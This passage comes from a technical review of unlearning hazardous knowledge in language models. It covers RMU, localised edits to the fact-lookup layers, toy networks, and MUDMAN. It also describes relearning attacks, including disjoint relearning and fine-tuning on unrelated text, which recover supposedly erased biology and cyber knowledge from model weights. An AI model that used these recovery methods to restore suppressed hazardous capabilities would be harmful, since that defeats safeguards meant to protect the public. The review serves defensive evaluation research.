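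Much of RMU's effect is therefore noise covering knowledge that the model still has. The remaining gap may be a more lasting loss, because neurons that now write noise can no longer write whatever useful content they wrote before. But the gap may instead be noise that the researchers failed to cancel.

Why this noise disrupts recall depends on its size, which the steering coefficient $c$ sets. Dang and colleagues follow their assumption, that every hazardous token's vector becomes $cu$ plus a small error $\epsilon$, through to the model's output. If $g$ stands for all the later layers and $W$ for the matrix that turns the final vector into vocabulary scores, then the scores for the next word are approximately

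$$W g(cu) + W J \epsilon$$

where $J$ describes how $g$ responds to small changes around $cu$. Only the second term varies from one hazardous question to another. Dang and colleagues argue that a larger $c$ may also make the scores more random. Their mathematics doesn't prove this, because $g$ is far too complicated to analyse fully, but in their measurements the highest score at each step was lower after RMU, which means that the model was less confident in its answers.

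In practice, $c$ has to be larger than the length of the vectors that RMU is meant to move. Suppose $c$ is 6.5 and training moves a vector halfway to its target. The result is half of the original vector plus 3.25 units of the random direction. If the original had a length of 3, the random part is more than twice as large as the remaining 1.5 units. If the original had a length of 20, the remaining 10 units are about three times as large as the random part, and later layers can still use them.

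This matches what Dang and colleagues found when they applied RMU to different layers of Zephyr-7B with $c$ fixed at 6.5. It worked in layers 3 to 10, where the vectors were shorter than 6.5, and failed from layer 11 onwards, where they were longer and hardly changed during training. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, sets $c$ to a multiple of each vector's original length and works in most layers. At layer 7, with a multiple of 5, it lowered biology accuracy to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for ordinary RMU. MMLU also fell slightly further, to 55.0% instead of 56.8%, and raising $c$ in ordinary RMU reduced MMLU by a similar amount.

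Unlearning can shift the model's representations in an arbitrary direction, but that direction has to stay the same throughout training. Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, trained Zephyr-7B to add a random vector to its usual representation of hazardous text. With one fixed vector, average accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. When they drew a new vector at every training step, the updates cancelled out and accuracy fell only to 53.1%. Training the model to remove a random direction instead of adding one also had little effect (50.2%).

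Adding a direction associated with truthful answers, instead of noise, also lowered WMDP accuracy, to 28.2%, and the model did better on a test of truthfulness. In these experiments, the training target is the original vector plus something else, so the loss doesn't require the original information to disappear. Huu-Tien and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may be "superficial masking" rather than true erasure.

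### A network small enough to read

In all of these experiments, researchers have to infer what a language model still stores. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) instead used networks so small that they could read the knowledge directly from the weights.

Each network had two layers and learned a logical formula such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)". It had to answer yes whenever all the variables in at least one bracket were true. Each bracket, or clause, represents a fact. After training, some first-layer neurons have large positive weights for the variables in a particular clause, and others suppress false positives. In the terms used for MLP layers, these first-layer weights are keys, and they show which variables the clause contains.

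The researchers erased one or two clauses with three methods, using settings that had stopped a test network from recognising the unwanted clause while preserving the others. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the unwanted clause. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to recognise the clause better, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original network. Distillation trains a network with random initial weights to imitate the original on everything except the clause. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks for up to 60 epochs (passes through the training data) and counted a clause as recovered when the network recognised 80% of its examples.

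The table covers formulas whose clauses share no variables. A cosine distance of 0 means the clause's pattern of weights is the same as before, and 1 means the two patterns are unrelated. Recovery times are medians for the runs that recovered.

| Erasure method | Cosine distance | Training on the erased clause | Training only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 7 epochs | 37 epochs (54% of runs failed) |
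| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 10 epochs | 14 epochs (17% failed) |
| Distillation | About 1 | 17 epochs | All runs failed |

Gradient ascent and the task vector left the clause almost perfectly legible in the key weights, even though the networks no longer responded to it. This is possible because a network's answer depends on a threshold. If a clause produces a signal of 1.02 and the network answers yes above 1, a reduction of 3% is enough to make it miss every example. (Cosine distance ignores changes in the overall size of the weights, but plots of the weights also looked very similar before and after.)

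The last column shows a small-scale version of disjoint relearning, so anything the networks recovered must have come from the weights. Recovery was even more common when clauses shared variables. The share of networks that failed to recover then fell to 17% for gradient ascent and to zero for the task vector, but was still 94% for the distilled networks. The shared-variable result is more relevant to language models because their facts share many features.

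Kodama and colleagues also tested whether unrelated training restores a clause through random drift that happens to push the weights back over the threshold, or by systematically reversing the erasure. For each neuron and clause, they calculated the share of the weights' movement during recovery that lay along the line of the earlier erasure. After task-vector erasure, this share averaged between 0.91 and 1.00, whereas random movement would give about 0.3 to 0.4 for clauses of four to eight variables. They concluded that training tends to restore the original encoding.

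Drift looks unlikely, but the measure may overstate the evidence for reversal. The variables in a clause are interchangeable, so almost any training tends to move their weights up or down together. Erasure and recovery would then change the weights along the same line even if nothing specifically linked the two. The share was also nearly as high for clauses that had not been erased.

A two-layer network has no attention and no separate stages of lookup and extraction, so these results cannot show where knowledge survives in a language model. They show that a network can fail every test of a fact while its weights still encode it, which is also the usual explanation for the relearning results on large models.

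### What "shallow" means

Researchers often call fine-tuning-based unlearning shallow, which can refer to how much of the knowledge it removes. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three levels: the model stops giving the answer, its internal representations of the knowledge weaken, or both the answers and the representations disappear. It places most gradient-based methods at the first level.

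*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared the vectors that models produced for the same text before and after unlearning. The vectors stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply after that. This fits the result of Hong and colleagues and suggests that most of fact lookup continues as before.

However, a change that appears in the final layers may have begun in earlier ones. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) found that gradients were largest in the final layers, but that updating only the last two layers unlearned poorly. Training probably makes small changes to many layers, which together alter the input to the last MLP layers enough to change which neurons fire. That would explain how coefficients can change so much when the key weights hardly move.

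After training with gradient difference or DPO, the model probably still retrieves much of the targeted knowledge but no longer turns it into an answer. In the last layers, this resembles a key edit, because the neurons' coefficients have changed. But those neurons mainly help express an answer that earlier layers have already found, and the trigger for the earlier memories that store the fact may work exactly as before. Nor is this a clean value edit, because the value weights still hold usable content.

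RMU intervenes early enough to disrupt lookup in the later layers, but it is shallow in the sense that much of this disruption depends on one added vector.

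## Fact lookup versus answer extraction as the place to edit

Fine-tuning with the usual losses can stop a model from giving an answer even though its earlier layers still retrieve it. One possible remedy is to train only the layers that retrieve the answer and freeze the rest. If those layers add "golf" to the vector for Michael Jordan's name instead of "basketball", the later layers have no basketball to extract, however someone words the question. Guo and colleagues tested this idea by applying the same training to different parts of the same models, which makes their study the most direct comparison of editing retrieval and editing extraction.

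### Finding the lookup layers

Guo and colleagues used three open models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For the athletes, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the sport from the model's internal vectors after each layer. A steep rise in probe accuracy across layers suggests that the model is adding the sport there. The rise came in layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in the other two models, much as in Pythia. The researchers treated the MLPs in these layers as the lookup stage. Some attention heads after layer 2 also affected how the models represented the sport, but they left these out because the heads might serve other functions.

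Probes work here because there are only three sports. The answers in CounterFact are too varied for that, so the researchers used path patching, which corrupts the signal on one connection between two parts of a model and measures how the final scores change. They applied it in two steps:

1. **Find the extraction parts.** They patched the direct connection from each attention head and MLP to the output. Parts that strongly changed the gap between the correct answer's score and a wrong answer's score count as answer extraction.
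2. **Find what supplies them.** They patched the connections from each MLP to those extraction parts. MLPs that changed the gap by more than 0.02 in this way count as fact lookup.

Guo and colleagues use the term "output tracing" for methods that skip the intermediate steps and rank parts of a model only by their effect on the final answer. Examples include causal tracing and attribution patching, which estimates similar effects much faster. They expected these methods to rank the parts that extract answers above those that look up facts, because a few late parts turn many different facts into answers, while lookup is spread across more parts.

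Their measurements only partly confirm this. In Gemma-7B, both methods gave their highest scores to later MLPs. But for one set of 16 CounterFact facts, causal tracing selected components containing 36% of the weights in the lookup MLPs and 30% of those in the extraction components. Attribution patching selected 9% and about 60%. A poor result for attribution patching is therefore good evidence against editing extraction, but one for causal tracing is harder to interpret because it selected similar shares of both.

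### The same training in different places

In each experiment, the researchers fine-tuned only the selected parts, using a loss with three terms to make the new answer more likely, preserve other facts, and preserve the model's predictions on general text. The lookup, output-tracing and random selections all had the same number of trainable weights. Two further baselines, in which the researchers trained all the MLPs or the whole model, had more.

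The editing tasks differed in how many facts they changed and how similar the changes were. One task reassigned 16 or 64 athletes, each to one of the two wrong sports. Another reassigned every athlete in one sport to golf. The CounterFact tasks replaced 16 or 64 facts, either all at once or in batches of 16.

Most edit locations worked about equally well on the training prompts, but differences appeared when the questions were multiple choice. On the task that edited individual athletes, models with edited lookup layers chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. The lead was small on the task that changed every athlete in one sport to golf.

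The researchers also tried to remove the link between all basketball players and their sport without replacing it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The multiple-choice questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Part trained | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
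| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random parts | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

After editing the extraction components chosen by attribution patching, the model never gave the right sport on the original prompt, but it still picked the right sport from a list more than three-quarters of the time. Training the lookup MLPs instead removed the answer in both formats and gave the highest MMLU score of the six methods.

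However, training the whole model also brought the multiple-choice score below 25%, and training all the MLPs came close. In this test, lookup's lead over output tracing is much larger than its lead over using no localisation. A model that knew nothing about these athletes should still pick basketball about a quarter of the time, so the model that scored 11% has probably learned to avoid that answer.

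On CounterFact, lookup edits carried over best to multiple-choice questions. They also carried over best to paraphrases, except when the researchers edited the facts in batches, where editing random parts of the model did better. Lookup edits changed the answers about neighbouring subjects least, although the other methods were only slightly worse.

A separate experiment used trained masks to set selected weights to zero, so that the edits being compared were exactly the same size. Editing fact lookup still worked better than editing answer extraction on multiple choice, but the two did not differ significantly on paraphrases or neighbouring facts.

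### How much of the old answer remained

In Guo and colleagues' disjoint relearning test, models edited with causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the answers left out of the retraining, compared with about 20% for lookup edits. Guessing among three sports would be right about 33% of the time, so only the 63% result is clear evidence of stored knowledge.

In the full results, the case for targeting the lookup layers is again weaker, because the researchers call training the whole model, all the MLPs, random MLPs or random parts of any kind competitive with it. This test therefore gives a good reason to avoid the parts that causal tracing selects, but only a weak reason to search for the lookup layers.

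The other tasks did not show which methods better resist relearning. When the edit changed every basketball player's sport to golf, all the models regained 100% accuracy, because a model that relearns the sport of half the players can reasonably apply it to the rest. On CounterFact, no model regained more than 7%, so the attack was too weak to distinguish between the methods.

The researchers also trained new probes on athletes whose sport had not changed, then used them to test whether the edited athletes' original sport was still represented inside the models. After output-tracing edits, the probes identified the original sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy. Their accuracy was lowest after lookup edits, falling towards zero in later layers. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model, all the MLPs or random MLPs worked about as well as the lookup edits.

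This supports the explanation that output tracing leaves lookup working. But the researchers had used the same kind of probe to choose the lookup layers for these athletes, so this measure was likely to favour lookup. The multiple-choice and relearning tests don't have this problem.

### An early stage, not a key

A lookup edit counts as a key-side edit by stage, because it acts early in recall. But the selected MLPs contain both key weights and value weights, and the training could change both. Probes detected the new sport in the edited athletes' vectors earlier than after any other edit, so the lookup layers were evidently writing different content. An athlete's name may now activate different neurons, or the same neurons may write something else. The study doesn't show which happened, but restoring the coefficients and value weights separately, as Hong and colleagues did for fine-tuned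 models, might.

The lookup stage is also a coarse target, with about 1.1 billion weights for the 16 CounterFact facts. Both ways of finding it depend on simple facts with a named subject and a short answer. Much of a model's knowledge of virology or network security does not have this form, so it is unclear whether the same layers would be the right ones to train.

### Does it help to know where a model stores a fact?

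Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where a model stores facts, and they justified editing the early and middle layters with ROME on the reasoning that a fact should be edited where it is stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether this reasoning holds for individual facts.

They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers and then edited the fact with ROME at each of them. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score:

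$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises $p$ from 0.2 to 0.9, the score is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

The size of a layer's tracing effect for a fact did little to predict the rewrite score from editing that layer. In most layers the correlation between the two was close to zero, and at layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, it was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

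The case is a little weaker than those figures suggest, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little for tracing to explain once the layer was known. But Hase and colleagues repeated the test with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact by making the true answer less likely. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

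Their explanation is that every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what another layer contributes. Suppose a late layer adds 2 to the score of "basketball". An edit that makes an earlier layer add 5 to "golf" changes the answer, but the late layer still adds 2 to "basketball". An edit can therefore get a high rewrite score by suppressing the old answer without removing it. The study did not test relearning or probe for the old answer.

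Hase et al. and Guo et al. agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found causal tracing a poor guide to where to edit. Hase et al. also found that the choice of layer mattered a great deal, and that an early or middle MLP was best even when tracing pointed elsewhere. They reject using tracing to choose a different layer for each fact, which the lookup edits did not involve.

### Maps that go out of date

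Even an accurate map of the model might not help, because training changes the model. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked these changes in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly identified a circuit for each task, a small set of weight matrices and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on that task. The attention parts of the circuits changed substantially, while the MLP parts were more stable.

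They then compared training the 800 matrices in the circuit at the start, training 800 random matrices with the same mix of attention and MLP, and training everything. On arithmetic, training the circuit worked better than training everything but no better than training the random matrices, so the benefit seems to have come from training fewer weights.

Chen and colleagues expected localisation to work better for factual knowledge, because factual knowledge depends more on MLPs. They tested this by unlearning WMDP's biology questions while trying to preserve accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of basic science questions. For contrast, they also unlearned induction (continuing a repeated pattern), which depends mostly on attention. The table gives accuracy in percent, converted from their forgetting scores for the two unlearned tasks.

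| Part trained | WMDP biology | OpenBookQA after unlearning biology | Induction | OpenBookQA after unlearning induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 31.5 | 46.7 | 12.7 | 32.4 |
| Random matrices | 28.4 | 44.1 | 4.8 | 35.9 |
| Located circuit | 26.4 | 45.7 | 4.5 | 36.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that localisation helps with biology, but only because MLP circuits happen to move slowly. They call its wider reputation an "illusion of effectiveness" that comes from testing it mostly on such tasks. This is a useful warning about skills, which may matter more in cybersecurity than in biology.

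The benefit for biology is small, however. Training the located circuit was two points better than training random matrices at forgetting and less than two points better at retention. Training the whole model preserved slightly more basic science than either. The biology scores are also so close to chance that there is little room for a difference, and a relearning test could have been more informative.

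Using the circuit that exists after fine-tuning to choose which parts of the model to train clearly improved results on arithmetic. But finding that circuit requires training the whole model once first.

### Storing the facts in a known place

In an ordinary model, nobody knows exactly which weights hold a fact, so localised unlearning may fail because it targets the wrong weights. Lee and colleagues removed this uncertainty by choosing where the facts to be forgotten were stored. They first trained a model on the retain set of fictitious authors, then taught it the forget set while allowing only a random 10% of the value vectors to change. Finally, they unlearned the forget set by training either those same value vectors or a different random 10%.

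Training the vectors that stored the knowledge made no significant difference compared with training random ones. This held for four unlearning methods (a form of gradient ascent, NPO, DPO and RMU) and two models, with five random seeds each. With NPO on Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the score for the trade-off between forgetting and retention (higher is better) was 0.619 for the true storage site and 0.625 for the random one. Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning does not depend on changing a particular set of weights.

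But when the researchers trained the random vectors, they froze the ones that had learned the facts. The new information therefore stayed in those weights, and training could only suppress it by making other neurons offset its effect. The experiment shows convincingly that testing a model's answers cannot reveal whether unlearning changed the right weights. It doesn't show whether the choice of which weights to change matters to someone who has access to them, because the researchers did not try to recover the facts.

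It also does not contradict the evidence for editing lookup, because both sets of value vectors came from random positions throughout the model, so neither set was concentrated in an early or late stage.

Real localisation methods have often done worse than random selection. Lee and colleagues tested three, one based on activations and two on gradients, and choosing value vectors at random gave a better trade-off than any of them in both models. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of selecting value weights. Random selection did better than seven of the other nine, including one designed to find where the model stores the facts.

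Qian and colleagues also planted synthetic facts in known parts of Qwen2.5-7B. Their localisation score ranked a true storage site above a false one about 98% of the time, but the storage site was the better place to unlearn for only 17 of 36 facts. Training a small add-on to the weights worked better than training the model's own weights for 35 of the 36. Because the add-on almost always worked better, the storage site had little chance to predict the better place to unlearn. The experiment is good evidence that ease of training can matter more than location, at least when success means forgetting with little collateral damage and nobody tries to reverse the forgetting.

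### When the right weights did seem to matter

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also fixed the storage site in advance but reached the opposite conclusion from Lee and colleagues. They continued pretraining two OLMo models (1 billion and 7 billion parameters) on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided these people into six groups and assigned each group a different random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights. Three groups supplied the details to forget, and the other three supplied the details to keep.

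The researchers then measured how precisely each unlearning method targeted the weights that stored the unwanted details. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means the method separates the storage weights from the others perfectly. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, a method that selects parts of the model by their gradients, scored about 0.50. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, scored between 0.51 and 0.52. For comparison, an oracle that applied gradient difference only to the correct weights scored about 0.91.

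The oracle also removed more of the unwanted information while doing less damage. The smaller model reproduced 1.6% of each unwanted email address with the oracle, compared with 17.7% with SimNPO, 36.8% with MemFlex and 63.2% with AlphaEdit. In the larger model, SimNPO's result was closer to the oracle's (9.8% against 1.6%), but it lowered the MMLU score by 28.8 points, compared with 1.5 for the oracle.

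Boglioni and colleagues tested whether the forgotten details would return by fine-tuning the models on questions about other invented people, then prompting them for the details up to 200 times. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses. SimNPO resisted as well as the oracle for phone numbers and driver's licences, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. High precision was therefore not necessary for resisting this attack, even if it often accompanied resistance.

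The low precision scores are also weaker evidence against these methods than they seem. The storage weights were scattered at random through almost every layer, so a method that selects whole layers or neurons can hardly score above 0.5. Editing the lookup layers would fail this test too, even if it worked well in an ordinary model.

The more serious problem is that, besides editing a different location from its rivals, the oracle used a different loss from SimNPO and trained far fewer weights. *LACUNA* has no control that applies gradient difference to an equal number of wrong weights, so the oracle's success could come partly from the loss or from the smaller number of weights. The choice of loss clearly matters. When Qian and colleagues compared selection methods on the larger *LACUNA* model, the ranking under gradient difference changed with the type of personal detail and even with the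 random seed.

Lee and colleagues ran the missing control and Boglioni and colleagues tested relearning, but neither did both. The athlete experiment did both, though less strictly. With the same loss and the same number of trainable weights, editing random MLPs resisted relearning almost as well as editing the lookup layers. This casts doubt on whether precise localisation explains all of the oracle's advantage, although the comparison covers only a few dozen athletes.

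## Which edits survive relearning

The athlete and *LACUNA* experiments both used relearning to check whether an edit had lasted, but they trained the edited models on different kinds of data, which affects what their results mean.

### Three ways to retrain a model

The simplest test trains the unlearned model on the facts it should have lost and measures how quickly they return. This gives a good estimate of the effort recovery would take for an attacker who already has those facts. It is weak evidence that the model still stores them, because the training can also teach them from scratch. A similar model that never saw the facts would provide a baseline. If that model needs 200 steps to learn them and the unlearned model needs only 20, some useful information probably survived the unlearning. Such a model is rarely available, and Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove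 Information from Language Model Weights?*, see the lack of a reliable baseline as the main problem with measuring relearning time. Some defences also work by slowing fine-tuning, which can make stored knowledge appear to be gone.

Disjoint relearning avoids this problem, provided that the facts used for training don't help predict the tested ones. A negative result is less conclusive, because the facts may be gone or regaining access to one fact may not help with another. Deeb and Roger give the example of a method that hides each fact in a different part of the model.

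Other tests train the model on text that contains none of the removed facts and may come from a different field. If the model then recovers the facts, this is very strong evidence that they were still stored, because the training almost certainly didn't teach them. But this is also the weakest attack, because nothing in the text specifically rewards the model for using the removed knowledge. The knowledge may therefore still be stored even if the model doesn't recover it.

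### What disjoint relearning found

Deeb and Roger define removal by what someone could infer from the weights. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The correct answer is 1948. If it were 1949 instead, the unlearned weights should not differ in any predictable way.

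Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They randomly split a collection of independent facts into a training part $T$ and a test part $V$, unlearn both, fine-tune the model on $T$ and test it on $V$. They then compare the result with the original model after the same fine-tuning:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

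Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on random incorrect answers. There were four forget sets:

- the years of major events in the 20th century
- MMLU questions, grouped into categories that share little information
- WMDP questions, without those that overlap or test skills
- the birth years of invented people, which the researchers first had to teach the model.

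Each attack used 628 facts for training and 157 for testing. The researchers unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions. They chose unlearning settings that reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%, and gave the attacker the best of six learning rates, which set the size of each training step.

For the three sets of facts from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. This measure slightly overstates recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, or 79% of the original model's margin over chance. Even so, most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

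On the event-years dataset, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set had fallen to 25%, but retraining still brought back most of the removed facts.

On the invented birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the other two methods' rates were below 35%, not far from chance. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after training on $T$, so the facts were close to independent. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, experiments that teach a model fictitious facts and then remove them, as many of the localisation studies did, may overstate how well the same method would work on biology learned in pretraining.

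They also checked whether the attack could recover knowledge that was certain to still be in the weights. They taught a model invented birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, so only the first half could store them. Then they froze the first half and unlearned some of the birthdays by training the second half, using other birthdays as the retain set. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unwanted birthdays and stayed at 82% on the others. Retraining on part of the unwanted set quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The attack can therefore undo suppression in later layers, even when only some people's birthdays are suppressed.

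Disjoint relearning could still miss stored content. Suppose a recognition-side edit made a memory respond only to a secret phrase, and the edited model also resisted fine-tuning. The test would not detect the memory, but anyone who knew the phrase could retrieve it in full. The test also needs facts that don't help predict each other, which is hard to arrange for a skill such as coding, where learning one part usually helps with the next.

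### Recovery from other text

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared relearning from the forget set, the retain set and unrelated text. Models recovered with all three, but fastest with the forget set. In the main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

One of their results shows that a collapse in performance can be misleading. They applied gradient ascent to the open model Yi-6B 100 times in succession, each time to remove a new batch of paper abstracts and computer code. Accuracy fell from 78.9% to 9.1% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 6.2% on the retain set. Relearning on the forget set raised the scores to 80.0% and 65.0%, respectively. The retain score is more informative because the relearning data did not include the retain set, so most of what the model needed must still have been in the weights. When the researchers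 unlearned with a learning rate six times as high, gradient ascent destroyed the model, and neither score recovered after relearning (2.1% and 1.8%).

WAGLE, a more selective method, trains only the most influential weights. Combined with gradient difference, it reduced accuracy on the forget set to 27.8%, and training on unrelated text raised this only to 31.5%. In a milder version, training on part of the retain set raised accuracy from 37.8% to 46.9%. Xu and colleagues call this "seemingly irreversible" forgetting without catastrophic damage. But the first model had lost 14 points on the retain set. Neither run retrained on the forget set, which had been the most effective source in the other experiments, so the attack on WAGLE may have been weaker.

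### Why a silent neuron is hard to retrain

Whether an edit survives relearning depends partly on whether training can reach the edited weights. For the toy neuron, the contribution to the score of "basketball" is $z = av$, where $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(k \cdot x)$ is the coefficient. Its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial v} = a, \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial k} = \begin{cases} v\,x & \text{if } k \cdot x > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

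To raise $z$, an attacker moves each weight along its gradient. If the neuron is inactive on the training input, both gradients are zero and neither weight changes.

The original neuron had key weights (1, 0.5) and a value of 2, and it contributed 2.0 on the prompt. The table shows the result of one training step of size 0.5 after each edit.

| Edit | Trained on | New key | New value | Contribution on the prompt |
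|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value set to 0 | Prompt (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value set to 0 | Paraphrase (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Value set to 0 | Unrelated prompt (0, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Key set to (−0.1, 0.5) | Prompt | (−0.1, 0.5) | 2 | 0 |
| Key set to (−0.1, 0.5) | Paraphrase | (0.7, 1.1) | 2.11 | 1.48 |
| Key set to (−0.1, 0.5) | Unrelated prompt | (−0.1, 1.5) | 2.25 | 0 |

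After the value edit, the neuron still fires on all three inputs, so training on any of them starts to rebuild the value. Two more steps on the prompt would raise the contribution to 2.84, above its original level. Training on the unrelated prompt also restores some of the old answer, because both prompts use the same value.

After the key edit, training on the prompt leaves the neuron unchanged, no matter how many steps are taken. But a single step on the paraphrase restores about three-quarters of the neuron's original contribution, much more than a step does after the value edit. The paraphrase still activates the neuron weakly, and the intact value of 2 makes the key's gradient large. That value also supplies the old content as soon as the neuron fires. A silent neuron therefore withstands retraining only while no training example activates it, and an attacker can train on many different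 wordings.

A wider key edit is harder to reverse. With the key set to (−0.4, 0.5), the neuron doesn't activate on the paraphrase either. The attacker would need another input that still activates it, such as (0.6, 0.8), and one step on that input would restore only 0.42.

Once a neuron stops firing on hazardous text, further unlearning on that text cannot change the neuron's value weights, so the hazardous content stays in them. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore switch off a memory and then be unable to erase it.

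In a gated MLP, where a neuron's output is $z = f(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)\,v$, whether training can switch a silenced neuron back on depends on which of the two key matrices silences it. If $f$ is ReLU and the gate's product $g \cdot x$ is negative, every gradient is zero. But if the gate is open and the neuron is silent because $u \cdot x = 0$, the gradient for the up-projection is $f(g \cdot x)\,v\,x$, and training can switch the neuron back on.

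This protection is weaker in real models for several reasons. Llama uses SiLU, a smooth function, instead of ReLU. SiLU's slope is 0.45 at −0.1, so the narrow key edit would hardly impede training. At −5 the slope is about −0.03, which leaves a small gradient. Training can also change earlier layers until their output activates the neuron again, or other neurons can take over its role. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Lo, Cohen and Barez in which researchers removed a concept from models, and the models quickly learned to represent it again using neurons with similar meanings.

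### Which matrices are worth editing?

MUDMAN is a training method that prepares for relearning during unlearning. It repeats four steps:

1. **Train an adversary.** MUDMAN makes a copy of the model and trains it on the forget set, as an attacker would.
2. **Find the unlearning gradient.** It calculates on this copy how the weights should change to remove the knowledge. Sondej and colleagues suggest that this helps because the adversary has reactivated the silent parts of the network, so gradients can reach them.
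3. **Normalise the gradient.** It rescales the gradient to a fixed size, because unlearning otherwise slows down as the gradients shrink.
4. **Mask disruptive changes.** It applies the gradient to the main model, but only to weights where it has the same sign as a running average of the gradients on the retain set. If unlearning would lower a weight that the retain set needs higher, that weight stays as it is.

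Sondej and colleagues tested Pythia-14M, SmolLM-135M and Llama-3.2-1B, which range from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. To compare parts of the models, they trained only selected matrices, limited the damage to performance on the retain set, and measured how much of the unlearning remained after a fixed amount of relearning.

| Matrix | Role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, or first MLP matrix in Pythia | Key weights | Best and most consistent |
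| Up-projection in gated MLPs | Key weights | Possible candidate |
| Attention value and output matrices | Select and write what attention copies | Possible candidates |
| Attention query and key matrices | Decide where attention looks | Too disruptive, best left out |
| Down-projection | Value weights | Too disruptive, best left out |

In every model, the best matrix to edit was the one that feeds the activation function. Sondej and colleagues think this is probably because only these matrices can deactivate a neuron, which then prevents relearning from updating its incoming or outgoing weights. This result is the most direct evidence for editing key weights, and it closely fits the gradient argument.

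The down-projections may instead have done badly because changing them harmed general performance more, not because relearning restored them more easily. Every edit had to stay within the same limit on damage, so a matrix that affects general performance less can take a stronger edit. All three models also use smooth activation functions, so the argument about silent neurons is only approximate for them.

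The researchers also tried methods meant to block relearning directly, such as adjusting neurons' outgoing weights so that no gradient would flow back through them. None worked as well as ordinary gradient-based unlearning. The researchers tested these methods only on the smallest model and mostly one at a time, but if the gate succeeded mainly by blocking gradients, at least one of them might have been expected to do better.

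To test the removal of hazardous knowledge, Sondej and colleagues made models unlearn and then relearn a collection of molecular biology texts, and tested them on WMDP's biology questions. They allowed scores on MMLU, excluding its biology and health questions, to fall by at most one point. A model without any unlearning scored 43.5% after the same relearning. MUDMAN ended with a lower score than an adapted version of TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), an earlier method that also trains against a simulated attacker. The researchers report a 40% improvement over TAR overall, mostly because of the masking.

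These results support MUDMAN as a whole but add no evidence for editing key weights, because every method compared trained only the gates or first MLP matrices. Accuracy also started only 18.5 points above the 25% expected from guessing. A more serious weakness is that the researchers ran hundreds of trials to tune each defence against one fixed relearning procedure, whereas Deeb and Roger tuned the attack. Sondej and colleagues themselves recommend disjoint relearning to test whether MUDMAN removes knowledge or only makes it harder to recover.

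### Why PISCES also resisted relearning

PISCES edits only down-projections, yet in Llama it resisted relearning much better than the methods Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared it with. This is surprising if down-projections are a bad place to edit. Precision may partly explain it. MUDMAN's comparison allowed training to change any weight in the down-projections, including those that other knowledge depends on. PISCES changes only selected features in selected neurons, so it can make a strong edit without doing much damage elsewhere.

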